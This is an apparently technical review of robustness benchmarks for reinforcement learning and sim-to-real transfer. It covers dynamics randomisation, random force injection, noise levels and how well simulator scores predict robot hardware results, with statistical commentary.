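In Robust-Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues test agents under a disturbance, using both agents trained with noise ("in-training" evaluation) and agents trained without it ("post-training" evaluation). When they added random noise to PPO's observations or actions on HalfCheetah, performance fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell most if the agent had trained without noise.

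Most of their other experiments use the in-training procedure, so a low score can mean that the agent never learned the task properly. For example, the robust algorithm OMPO did much worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed constant. But the varying gravity ranged from normal to twice normal and averaged 1.5 times normal, so part of the drop could come from the extra weight rather than the variation. A run with gravity fixed at 1.5 times normal would separate the two effects.

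The algorithms also reacted differently to disturbances in training. When Gu and colleagues added noise to the actions on Walker2d, an algorithm for learning under safety constraints called CRPO got worse quickly, while the related PCRPO scored higher with noise than without it.

They also used a large language model to choose the disturbance. At intervals, their program gave the model the robot's observation and its latest rewards, and asked for a slightly altered observation. On Ant, this lowered PPO's return more than uniform random noise from the same range did. Disturbing the agent every 100 steps hurt performance more than disturbing it every 500 steps. This attack changes the agent's observations, not the transition model, but a tester could use the same approach to choose forces or masses.

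### How far robust training helped in RobustRLlib

Chen and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far. Its main part covers 20 algorithms (six standard and 14 robust) and 220 perturbation configurations. Eight of the algorithms learn online, by acting in the simulator, and 12 learn offline, from recorded data. Each group has its own 110 configurations, so no algorithm is tested on all 220. Each result comes from five training runs and 20 episodes per agent.

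The robust algorithms scored higher on average at all four severity levels. Their lead was 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the most severe, and both groups' scores fell as the changes grew. A lead in points can shrink even when both groups lose the same share of their scores. If a large change halved every agent's score, for example, a lead of 10.3 points would become 5.15. The smaller lead therefore doesn't necessarily mean that robust training stops working under large changes.

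The lead also depends on what each robust algorithm started from. Most of them add something to a standard algorithm, so Chen and colleagues calculated the gain over that base algorithm as well as the gain over the average of all six standard ones:

| Type of robust algorithm | Gain over its own base | 95% interval | Gain over all six standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | +5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 | +9.5 |
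| Online, perturbed training environment | +6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 | +9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 | +2.9 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 | +7.6 |
| Offline, generative model of the future | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 | +9.8 |

The two gain columns don't always cover the same algorithms, because some algorithms have no matching base. The last row gives the cleanest comparison, since all three of its algorithms build on IQL. They beat the standard group by 9.8 points but IQL by only 2.5, and the interval for the 2.5-point gain includes zero. About three quarters of their lead over the standard group comes from starting with a good base algorithm.

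The intervals come from resampling the five training seeds. With so few seeds, resampling underestimates the standard error by about 11%, so correct intervals would be somewhat wider.

Unequal training may account for part of the online gains. ATLA and ATLA-SA, two of the algorithms with a changed learning rule, trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm, PPO, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it. Measuring how much the extra steps contributed would require training PPO for 5 million steps too.

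On the three locomotion robots, the mildest level also falls within the training range of DR-SAC, which adds dynamics randomisation to the standard algorithm SAC. DR-SAC trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength within 10% of nominal, so only the other three levels test it outside that range.

The overall averages combine very different tasks. Three of the six tasks in each group are the locomotion robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so these make up half of an algorithm's overall score. Every task has the same weight, but FetchReach has fewer configurations than Hopper, so one FetchReach configuration counts three times as much as one Hopper configuration. The ranking also changes with the task, so the overall ranking would mislead someone choosing an algorithm for a maze. Algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally did better on the locomotion robots, while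 algorithms that learn only from recent experience, such as PPO, did better in the online maze and in car racing.

### Stated targets and combined changes

The designers of a robust algorithm usually say which kind of disturbance it should withstand. To check these claims, Chen and colleagues tested the algorithms on Hopper with separate disturbances to observations, actions, dynamics and timing. Among the online algorithms, DR-SAC did best under changed dynamics, as intended, and also under delayed actions, even though it had never trained with delays. ATLA-SA, designed for disturbed observations, did best when either observations or actions were disturbed. Among the offline algorithms, the best one varied with the kind of disturbance.

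They conclude that an algorithm's stated target doesn't reliably predict where it will be strong. The online results suggest that the target is still somewhat informative, since both leaders were at least good at what they were designed for. But RARL also targets changed dynamics and did not lead in that test. ATLA-SA's wider success may be partly due to its memory of the last 100 steps, which lets the agent detect a lasting disturbance and adjust to it. Each of these rankings comes from about five settings of one task, so testing a different robot could easily produce different leaders.

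The label "robust" isn't a reliable guide either. In Xu and colleagues' piano tasks, ordinary SAC was one of the two algorithms most robust to noise in actions and rewards, ahead of some algorithms designed for robustness.

Combined changes were much harder than single ones. Chen and colleagues tested their strongest online algorithm, ATLA-SA, and their strongest offline one, RORL, under several changes at once. On Hopper, they varied friction, mass and motor strength, added noise to the motor commands, delayed the commands by one or two steps, and pushed the robot with 119 newtons every 625 steps. On Pusher, where an arm pushes an object to a goal, they varied the physics, added sensor noise, made the timing irregular, and moved the goal by 25 centimetres.

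Both algorithms' scores fell below half of their nominal values. Changes in dynamics reduced scores the most on both tasks. On Hopper, delays alone reduced the score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot falls when it corrects too late. On Pusher, moving the goal reduced the score by about a quarter.

Three changes combined can cut the score below half even if they don't make each other worse. If each change alone leaves 79% of the score and their effects multiply, 49% is left. To detect an interaction, a tester would compare the combined result with the product of the individual results. Some combinations in the Pusher test may also be impossible for any policy, in which case the nominal score is too high a standard for that test.

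### Success rates and safety limits

A high return can also hide how the agent achieved it. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, a simulated Franka arm has to open a drawer by more than 30 centimetres. They ran 14 conditions, each with one property, such as handle friction or command delay, set outside its training range. They also recorded a cost whenever the arm came too close to its joint limits, and set a cost budget for each episode.

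DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO each opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, but DR-PPO stayed within the joint-limit budget in 0% of episodes and SPiDR-PPO in 84%. Both train PPO with randomised dynamics. SPiDR-PPO also limits the cost during training and adds a penalty where the randomised simulators predict different next states.

A tester who looked only at success would judge DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO equal, although DR-PPO exceeded the cost budget in every episode and SPiDR-PPO exceeded it in about one in six. DR-PPO's training objective didn't include the cost, so the result doesn't show that randomisation makes an arm unsafe.

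On the G1 humanoid, the two policies with the highest scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The main score averages the return over five conditions, only one of which involves a delay, so a policy can score well overall despite this weakness. Reporting the score for each condition would reveal the weakness.

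### A policy that works from camera images

Chen and colleagues also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. They trained it further on recorded demonstrations of two robot arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then perturbed it in a simulator in eight ways.

The policy kept 0.95 of its nominal score under the largest change in gravity, but 0.33 under the strongest image blur. The size of a change in the image was a poor predictor of how much the score fell. The blur altered the images by about 13%, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and barely lowered the score. Blurring may remove the edges that show where the battery and the slot are, whereas brightening keeps them in the image.

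There is no common scale for comparing a change in gravity with blur, and the comparison covers only one trained model on one task. The score measures how closely the arms' joints follow the recorded demonstration, not whether the battery ends up in the mouse. An arm could follow the recording almost perfectly under stronger gravity and still drop the battery, or it could take a different path and insert the battery correctly.

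## Randomised simulators as preparation for real robots

Dynamics randomisation trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, each with different physics, in the hope that the real robot will behave like one of them. Agents trained without noise sometimes did better in small games, but a robot policy trained in a single version of a simulator can fail every time on the hardware. Training with varied physics prevents many of these failures. It works best for simulator errors that can be corrected by changing the simulator's parameters, but real robots also differ from simulators in other ways.

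### What separates a simulator from a robot

A simulator can have wrong parameter values or wrong equations. If a robot's arm weighs 2.2 kg and the simulator uses 2 kg, training on masses from 1.8 to 2.4 kg will include the real mass. But real gears have backlash, a little play that lets the motor turn before the joint moves. If the equations leave out this play, no mass or damping value will reproduce it.

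The table shows which differences a range of parameter values can cover. Most of them come from the survey by Aljalbout and colleagues.

| Difference | Example | Can a parameter range cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values | Mass, friction or motor strength is off by 10% | Yes, if the range contains the true value |
| Delays | Commands arrive 10 ms late | Yes, if the simulator can hold commands back |
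| Sensing | Noisy joint angles, a camera mounted 1 cm too low | Mostly |
| Wear and heat | A joint loosens over months | Yes for slow changes in a modelled quantity |
| Contact | Materials deform, and friction changes with sliding speed | Only partly, because the contact formula stays the same |
| Backlash and flexing | A link bends under load | Not if the simulator has only rigid links and ideal joints |
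| Cable drag | A power cable pulls harder in some poses | Not unless the simulator includes the cable |
| Numerical error | Small solver errors add up over a long task | No |

*SILO* (2026), a method for robots that route cables, addresses the last of these, as well as differences between simulated and real motor controllers. Both problems would remain even if the simulator modelled the physics perfectly. *SILO* therefore keeps the simulator running during deployment, and the robot follows the simulated motion instead of repeating the simulated actions.

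### Dynamics randomisation step by step

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a policy entirely in simulation for a seven-jointed arm that pushes a puck across a table. The reward was 0 while the puck was within 7 cm of its target and −1 otherwise.

They first chose 95 parameters to vary, including the mass of every link, the damping of every joint, the puck's mass and friction, the height of the table, the controller's gains (how strongly the motors correct an error in joint angle), the time between actions, and the sensor noise. The ranges are wide, from 0.25 to 4 times the nominal value for link masses and from 0.2 to 20 times for joint damping.

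At the start of each episode, the program draws a value μ for the parameters and keeps most of them fixed until the end, about four seconds later. Sensor noise and the time between actions change at every step. An action lasts 40 milliseconds plus a random extra time, whose average is between 1 and 8 milliseconds in any one episode. This stands in for the delays of the real controller. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average return over the draws:

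maximise over π: average over μ of J(π, P_μ)

The policy doesn't receive μ, but it can adapt because it uses an LSTM, a type of neural network with memory, which takes in the state and the previous action at each step. The network that estimates returns does receive μ, which makes its estimates more useful. It is used only during training, so the robot doesn't need it.

Peng and colleagues tested the policies on the real arm after very little calibration. The simulated tests used random physics in every episode.

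| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, with LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomised, sees the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomised, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The memoryless policy trained with randomisation succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts and the one trained without it in 0 of 10, so the benefit of randomisation is clear even with so few trials. The LSTM's lead on hardware is only about one and a half standard errors.

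They also trained LSTM policies with one parameter or group of parameters held fixed. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed link masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. Varying the time between actions and adding sensor noise therefore mattered more than varying the link masses, although someone listing physical parameters might easily leave out timing and noise.

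In another test, they stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck. The simulator contained nothing like it, yet the policy succeeded 91% of the time. However, the task leaves room for error because the puck can't fall over, the target is wider than the puck, and the arm can correct a bad push with another one.

### Random forces instead of a parameter list

Setting ranges for dozens of parameters takes a lot of work. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, compared this with a simpler method, random force injection. The parameters stay fixed, and the program adds a new random force to every joint and movable object at each time step:

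mass × acceleration + velocity and gravity terms = motor torques + contact forces + random forces

They trained policies for a seven-jointed arm on three tasks: reaching a point, pushing a block, and tilting a plate so that an object slides to a target. The table shows how often memoryless policies succeeded on the real arm in the first two tasks, with 21 trials per result.

| Training | Reaching | Pushing |
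|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 19% | 19% |
| Randomised parameters | 62% | 33% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% |
| Random forces, sensor noise and sensor delays | 71% | 38% |

Parameter randomisation had 56 values to tune for reaching and 67 for pushing, and tuning them took several days. Random forces had between 7 and 13 values, which took a few hours to tune. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse than parameter randomisation, because neither method was clearly better on other measures.

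The policy trained with random forces may have done better at pushing partly because it had an easier learning task. It succeeded in 100% of episodes in its own simulator, while the policy trained with randomised parameters succeeded in only 55% in its own. Because the second policy hadn't mastered its simulator, its results on hardware are a poor test of whether randomising parameters helps there.

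Adding memory did not help here. Policies with an LSTM succeeded in at most 38% of real trials on either task, however they were trained. At 10 actions per second, an episode had only 60 to 80 steps. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that this was too short for the policy to infer the physics, or that the networks needed more tuning.

Random forces can imitate the effect of a wrong simulator parameter because the error acts like a missing force. Suppose a part weighs 1 kg in the simulator and 1.5 kg in reality. A push of 3 N accelerates the real part at 2 m/s², and the simulated part would accelerate at the same rate if an extra force of 1 N opposed the push. For a push of 6 N, the opposing force would have to be 2 N. A random force may happen to be the right size, but it won't grow with the push. Training with random forces therefore exposes the policy to some of the states that a heavier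 part would produce, but doesn't teach it how a heavier part responds.

One remedy is to make the forces less random. *HiLo* (2025), a method for training humanoid robots, combines torques redrawn at every simulation step with an offset that, in half of the episodes, stays constant throughout. The offset acts more like a parameter shift than the redrawn torques do.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, go further by making the extra torque depend on the robot's state. At the start of each episode, the program gives a small neural network random weights. The network turns the robot's state into extra joint torques of up to 50 newton-metres. Each episode therefore has its own consistent error in the dynamics, which can behave like a spring in the joints or like friction that varies with speed.

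The researchers compared this with parameter randomisation and random forces on TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid. In one simulated test, the robot's target walking speed was 0.8 m/s, and they added joint springs that no policy had trained with.

| Training | Speed, nominal physics | Speed, maximum joint damping and friction | Speed, springs in the joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised parameters | 0.42 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
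| Random forces | 0.72 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| State-dependent torques | 0.83 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The randomised-parameter policies walked at about half the intended speed even with nominal physics, so they were a weak comparison here. The hardware results are more persuasive. All three methods worked about equally well on the laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, the policies trained with randomised parameters all fell, those trained with random forces had mixed results, and those trained with state-dependent torques all crossed it.

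The ranking of the two older methods depends on the test. In a simulator with physics drawn from the usual parameter ranges, the randomised policies succeeded in 94% of episodes and the random-force policies in 82%. That test included sensor noise and pushes, which only the randomised policies had encountered in training. The state-dependent method reached 99.7% without that training.

### Too little noise and too much

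The amount of noise in a simulator affects how well controllers transfer to real robots. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. They evolved its neural network controllers by repeatedly copying the better networks in a population with small random changes.

They measured how much the real robot's sensors and wheels fluctuated, then ran the simulator with no noise, with the measured amount and with twice that amount. For each noise level and task, they evolved five controllers and loaded them onto the robot. They judged by eye, on a scale up to 10, how closely the real behaviour matched the simulated one:

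| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Moving towards a lamp | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Across both tasks combined, the measured level scored better than each of the others by more than two and a half standard errors. The scores are subjective, though, and the researchers graded their own experiment.

The account of individual failures is stronger evidence because it explains why they happened. One controller that had evolved without noise circled the arena in simulation by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this path and hit objects on the side where the controller was blind.

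A controller evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received slightly too little light to drive the wheels. In the simulator, noise regularly pushed both readings over the threshold together, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were steadier, so the robot jittered from side to side and barely advanced. The controller depended on noise that the real sensors didn't have, so making a simulator noisier than reality isn't always safe.

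### Choosing the ranges

Researchers also have to decide how wide to make the parameter ranges, and *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) finds that they still do this largely by trial and error. The table compares the pushing arm's ranges with those for TOCABI (when trained with randomised parameters) and for a humanoid with a depth camera in *SSR* (2026).

| | Pushing arm | TOCABI | Humanoid with depth camera |
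|---|---|---|---|
| Link mass, relative to nominal | 0.25 to 4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Controller gains or motor strength, relative to nominal | Gains 0.5 to 2 | Motors 0.8 to 1.2 | Gains 0.9 to 1.1, motors 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Friction | Puck: 0.1 to 5 | Ground: 0.6 to 1.4 times nominal | Ground: 0.2 to 1.25 |
| Delay | 1 to 8 ms on average | 0 to 10 ms | 0 to 2 control steps |
| Pushes | None | Up to 0.5 m/s | Up to 0.4 m/s, every 12 s |

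The humanoids' ranges are much narrower for the robot itself, but can still be wide for the ground. *PHUMA* (2025), a collection of humanoid movements, uses gains within 10% of nominal and a friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.6. This makes sense if the designers can measure their own motors but can't know which floor the robot will walk on.

Some ranges depend on the robot's task. *Push the Limit* (2026), which trains a full-sized humanoid to sprint, changes the robot's velocity by up to 1 m/s every 5 to 10 seconds. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), which trains a legged robot to explore mazes, delays the robot's measurements of ground height by up to 60 milliseconds.

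Designers often revise the ranges after seeing the robot move. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for humanlike walking, the researchers varied joint friction for the Atlas robot because its ankle linkage tends to stick. On another humanoid, the Unitree G1, the ankles were too stiff in the first hardware runs, so the researchers added rougher ground halfway through training, after the policy had learned the style of movement on a flat surface.

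Researchers call such transfer "zero-shot" because the policy never trains on real data, but each revision tunes the training to the robot used in the test. Valassakis and colleagues limited this tuning by allowing themselves at most two revisions.

It may seem safest to make every range as wide as possible. However, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained this way can become too cautious even on the nominal robot. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a robot has one push to move an object 1 metre, and a push of strength u moves it k × u metres. The policy doesn't know k, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 − w and 1 + w. The push with the smallest average squared error is

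u = (average of k) / (average of k²) = 1 / (1 + w²/3)

If w = 0.1, the best push is 0.997, and the object stops 3 mm short on the nominal robot, where k = 1. If w = 0.9, the best push is 0.79 and the object stops 21 cm short. The policy pushes less hard because too strong a push causes a larger error when k is large. With a second push and a memory, it could infer k from how far the object moved and correct the error. Memory can therefore reduce the error caused by a wide range, as long as the policy learns to use it.

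The plate-tilting task on the real arm shows this kind of caution. The memoryless policy trained without randomisation dropped the object in every trial. The one trained with randomised parameters never dropped it but never reached the target either. The one trained with random forces dropped it in 57% of trials and reached the target in 14%. Each policy had only seven trials, so the exact percentages mean little.

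### Starting from measurements of the robot

Measurements from the real robot allow the simulator's parameters to be randomised over narrower ranges. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends estimating the parameters first, then randomising them only within the uncertainty that remains. Valassakis and colleagues did part of this by sending the same commands to the real and simulated arms, then adjusting the simulated gains, damping and friction until the movements matched.

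Researchers can also use measurements to correct the simulator's equations. He and Xu describe an early four-legged robot for which randomisation was enough only after the researchers improved the simulator's motor model. For another four-legged robot, ANYmal, researchers replaced the motor formula with a neural network trained on data from the real motors. Policies trained in that simulator worked on the robot without further training and could get it back up after a fall. A more recent method, ASAP, uses recorded runs of a humanoid to learn a correction to the simulated actions, then continues training the policy with the correction in place.

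Real data doesn't always show the cause of an error. Doubling both a part's mass and the strength of its motor leaves its acceleration unchanged, so recordings of the movement alone don't distinguish the two cases. Measurements also can't correct a contact formula that is too simple, as *TDC* (2026) points out for robots that handle objects.

These limits matter more for hands than for legs. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), on a robot hand that grasps by controlling force, attributes the slower progress in manipulation to poor touch sensors and motor models. Its method simulates touch, measures how motor current translates into torque, and trains with the remaining uncertainty about the motors. He and Xu expect randomisation to transfer touch less reliably than vision, but they found no controlled study of this.

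### A softer gripper for the remaining error

Designers can also change the robot so that the remaining errors do less harm. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) describes a policy trained to pick up objects using domain randomisation and a rigid simulated gripper. On the real robot, the policy ran with either a rigid gripper or a compliant one, which gives way when it presses against something.

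With the table 6 mm higher than expected, the rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and the compliant gripper in 63.3%. Safety stops fell from 53.3% with the rigid gripper to 16.7% with the compliant one. These percentages are consistent with 30 attempts per gripper. If so, the increase in lifts is about two standard errors and the decrease in safety stops is about three.

A compliant gripper helps because the same position error by the policy produces a smaller force. If each millimetre of error adds 10 N with a rigid gripper and 1 N with a soft one, a table that is 6 mm too high produces 60 N and 6 N respectively.

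Randomisation might have handled this change too, since table height is an easy parameter to vary. Peng and colleagues varied it over a range of 4 cm. But the soft gripper can also absorb errors that no parameter represents, such as a slightly bent finger. It improved performance even though it made the real robot's dynamics less like those of the simulator, in which the gripper was rigid.

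## Whether scores in a perturbed simulator predict performance on hardware

A perturbed simulator helps in choosing a policy for a robot only if the policies that score higher in it also do better on hardware. Researchers check how well a simulator predicts performance on hardware by running the same policies in both and comparing the scores. They have made many such comparisons with unperturbed simulators, and the scores often agreed closely. Few researchers have tested whether perturbing the dynamics improves the prediction, and their results don't show that it usually does.

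### Success rates, rankings and kinds of failure

A simulator can predict how often a policy will succeed on the robot, which of several policies will do best, or how a policy will fail. It may get one of these right and the others wrong. Here are the success rates of five invented policies on a robot and in two simulators:

| Policy | Robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 1% |
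| B | 30% | 20% | 2% |
| C | 50% | 35% | 4% |
| D | 75% | 70% | 8% |
| E | 90% | 65% | 60% |

The most common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation. If Rᵢ is the score of policy i on the robot, Sᵢ its score in the simulator, and R̄ and S̄ the averages, then

r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)²]

The correlation r equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Simulator 1 has r = 0.97, but its top-scoring policy is D, which succeeds 15 percentage points less often on hardware than the best policy. Simulator 2 has r = 0.74 and ranks all five policies correctly, although its success rates are too inaccurate to forecast those on hardware. Simulator 1's correlation is high largely because the weak policies are easy to tell from the strong ones.

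Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights ordering mistakes by the difference in real score between the policies involved. Each policy is assigned the largest difference in real score between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, or 0 if there is none. The MMRV is the average of these values over all policies. For Simulator 1, D and E each contribute 0.15, so the MMRV is 0.30/5 = 0.06. For Simulator 2 it is 0. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that the Pearson correlation is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, as they often do when someone has to choose between them.

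None of these measures shows whether the agent fails in the same way in simulation and on hardware. If a gripper drops the object in 20% of simulated attempts and crushes it in 20% of real ones, the success rates match, but an engineer relying on the simulator would try to fix the dropping instead of the crushing.

### Agents that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory room and built a copy of it in the Habitat simulator. They trained nine agents to drive to a given point using a camera or depth sensor, then tested each 45 times in the copy and 45 times on a small wheeled robot in the room. The robot runs took about 40 hours.

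With the settings of a public Habitat competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. A score that also rewards short paths had a higher correlation, 0.60, but 9 of the 36 pairs of agents still changed order between simulation and reality.

One cause was how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated agent that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stops when it touches something. The agents had learned to use this sliding to cut corners.

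Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings that gave the highest correlation. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random motor error. Turning off both sliding and motor error worked best, raising the correlation to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the path score. Five pairs of agents still changed order between the simulator and the robot. Because the search used the same nine agents and robot runs as the final correlations, the correlation might be lower for new agents.

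The published scores also suggest that the improvement was specific to the lab. The researchers ran the agents in simulated homes and offices too. The correlation between path scores there and on the robot works out at 0.74 with the competition settings, but only 0.24 with the retuned ones. Turning off sliding lowered one depth-sensing agent's score from 0.70 to 0.63 in the simulated lab and from 0.66 to 0.35 in the other buildings. Those buildings are more cluttered, so an agent that relies on sliding loses more there.

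### Robot arms in matched scenes

Li and colleagues studied arms that pick up cans, move objects and open drawers. Their policies learned from recordings of real robots, so the simulator served only for testing. The test environments, called SIMPLER, place simulated objects in front of photographs of the real background. Across two types of robot, the comparison covers about 1,500 episodes. For six policies on one robot, the average agreement over three tasks was:

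| How the policies were ranked | Pearson r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded actions | 0.31 | 0.375 |
| Simulator, average over scenes with randomised appearance | 0.78 | 0.143 |
| Simulator, appearance matched to the real scene | 0.92 | 0.056 |

One of the six was a snapshot from the start of training, which makes part of the ranking easy. Still, matching the scene clearly worked better than averaging over random variations of it.

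Altering the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm's joints raised the MMRV on the can task from 0.031 to 0.070 in one case and 0.100 in another. Altering the can's mass and the gripper's friction changed success rates by up to 15%, but agreement with the real robot stayed high. So an error in the arm's control distorted the ranking more than plausible errors in the objects did.

SIMPLER could also predict some weaknesses. Table tops in new plain colours lowered success by an average of 4% on the robot and 2% in simulation, while patterned ones lowered it by 25% and 24%. In simulation, one policy was unusually sensitive to the colour of the arm. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same weakness. This is strong evidence because the prediction came before the real test. However, it concerns appearance, and the researchers did no similar test for a change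 in dynamics.

### Rebuilt scenes and learned video models

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn a few minutes of video into a three-dimensional scene and add a physics simulator. They compared four general-purpose policies in six scenes, running each policy 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in simulation in each scene. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 and was never below 0.81. The simulated scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a shared benchmark that tests policies on real robots.

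A correlation from four policies is weaker evidence than it looks. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, r would be equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and would exceed 0.9 one time in 20. Good agreement in all six scenes makes chance an unlikely explanation, although the same four policies were tested in each.

Before the simulated tests, Jain and colleagues briefly trained every policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this training, simulated and real scores agreed too little to rank the policies accurately, but too much training also reduced the agreement. The policy tested in the simulator therefore differs slightly from the one on the robot. For comparison, they tested the policies on LIBERO, a popular set of hand-built simulated tasks. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their real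 performance ranged from poor to good.

Other researchers replace the physics simulator with a neural network that generates video of what would happen after each action. Jain and colleagues found that one such model, Ctrl-World, often generated impossible events when the robot touched an object, and that it ranked the policies wrongly. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a different video model, and its ranking closely matched RoboArena's. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also uses a learned simulator. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructs real scenes, and *WorldComposer* (2026) generates scenes that resemble real ones.

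| Study | Policies | Tasks or scenes | Agreement with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 4 | 6 | r = 0.9 on average |
| *DREAM* | 3 | 2 | r = 0.98 and 0.99, order correct |
| *WorldComposer* | 4 | 3 | r = 0.91 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | RoboArena episodes | r = 0.989 |
| *Interactive World Simulator* | 4, plus earlier snapshots | 4 | Strong positive correlation |

Absolute success rates were less reliable than rankings. In *DREAM*, simulated success was 7 to 14 points too low, except for one policy on one task. In *Interactive World Simulator*, scores were slightly too high. *WorldGym* (2025), another learned video model, preserved the order of policies but undervalued actions like those in its training data. The correct order in *DREAM* could also be due to chance, since a random ranking of three policies is right one time in six.

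Most of these tasks involve rigid objects, but *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) also reports strong agreement between simulation and hardware results for packing plush toys and routing rope.

All these studies achieve agreement between simulator and hardware scores by copying the real scene closely, not by perturbing its dynamics. They show that a simulator can rank policies well, and their results are the baseline a perturbed simulator would have to beat.

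### Whether adding noise improves the prediction

No study appears to have tested, across many policies and several robots, whether scores under injected dynamics noise predict hardware results better than nominal scores do. A few smaller experiments come close.

The search by Kadian and colleagues is one of them, because the motor error they varied is a form of per-step noise that changed how far the agent moved or turned after each command. Simulator scores correlated best with the robot's scores when the noise was switched off. Kadian and colleagues suggest that the noise model, which came from motion-capture measurements in earlier work, may not have matched their robot's conditions. Random errors also make scores from 45 runs less precise, which lowers the correlation even when the noise is realistic.

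The same noise may still have been useful in training. For each of the three types of sensor input, the agent trained with the full noise did better on the robot than the one trained with half of it.

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, made the most direct comparison. They took snapshots of a walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid from two training runs, after the reward had levelled off. They ranked 13 snapshots by how well the real robot stepped in place, and five others by how well it crossed foam pads, baseballs and plastic discs. In simulation, they replaced this terrain with random forces of up to 20 newtons on the ankles and feet. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the rankings in simulation and on the real robot.

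| Real test | Score used for the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping in place, 13 policies | Reward during training | Negative |
| Stepping in place, 13 policies | Undisturbed simulator | Below 0.25 |
| Stepping in place, 13 policies | Simulator with a trained adversary | Below 0.25 and slightly lower |
| Rough terrain, 5 policies, stability score | Undisturbed simulator | −0.3 |
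| Rough terrain, 5 policies, stability score | Simulator with random forces | −0.3 |
| Rough terrain, 5 policies, overall score | Simulator with random forces | 1.0 |

In the first two tests, disturbing the robot didn't improve the prediction. In the last test, the disturbed simulator ranked all five policies in the right order, which has a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. But Khor and Weng don't report how the undisturbed simulator ranked them, so the forces may not have improved the prediction there either.

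The low correlations are also uncertain. Spearman's coefficient between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.29 for 13 items and 0.5 for five. Snapshots from late in training are probably similar to one another, which makes them harder to rank than a set that includes one from early in training.

Khor and Weng's remedy changes the score instead of the physics. They record the states the robot visits in simulation, give more weight to those with low rewards, and rank the policies by the reweighted average. A number k limits how far the weights can move. Reweighting raised the correlation to 0.55 for stepping in place and as high as 0.9 for the stability score. However, the best k differed between tests, and they learned it only after running the robot.

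They also offer a proof that reweighting can never make the ranking less reliable. One step assumes that reweighting always reduces the variance of the reward, which is false. Suppose the reward is 0 if a robot has fallen and 1 otherwise. If the robot has fallen in 1% of the recorded states and the new weights raise this to 5%, the variance rises from 0.010 to 0.048. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

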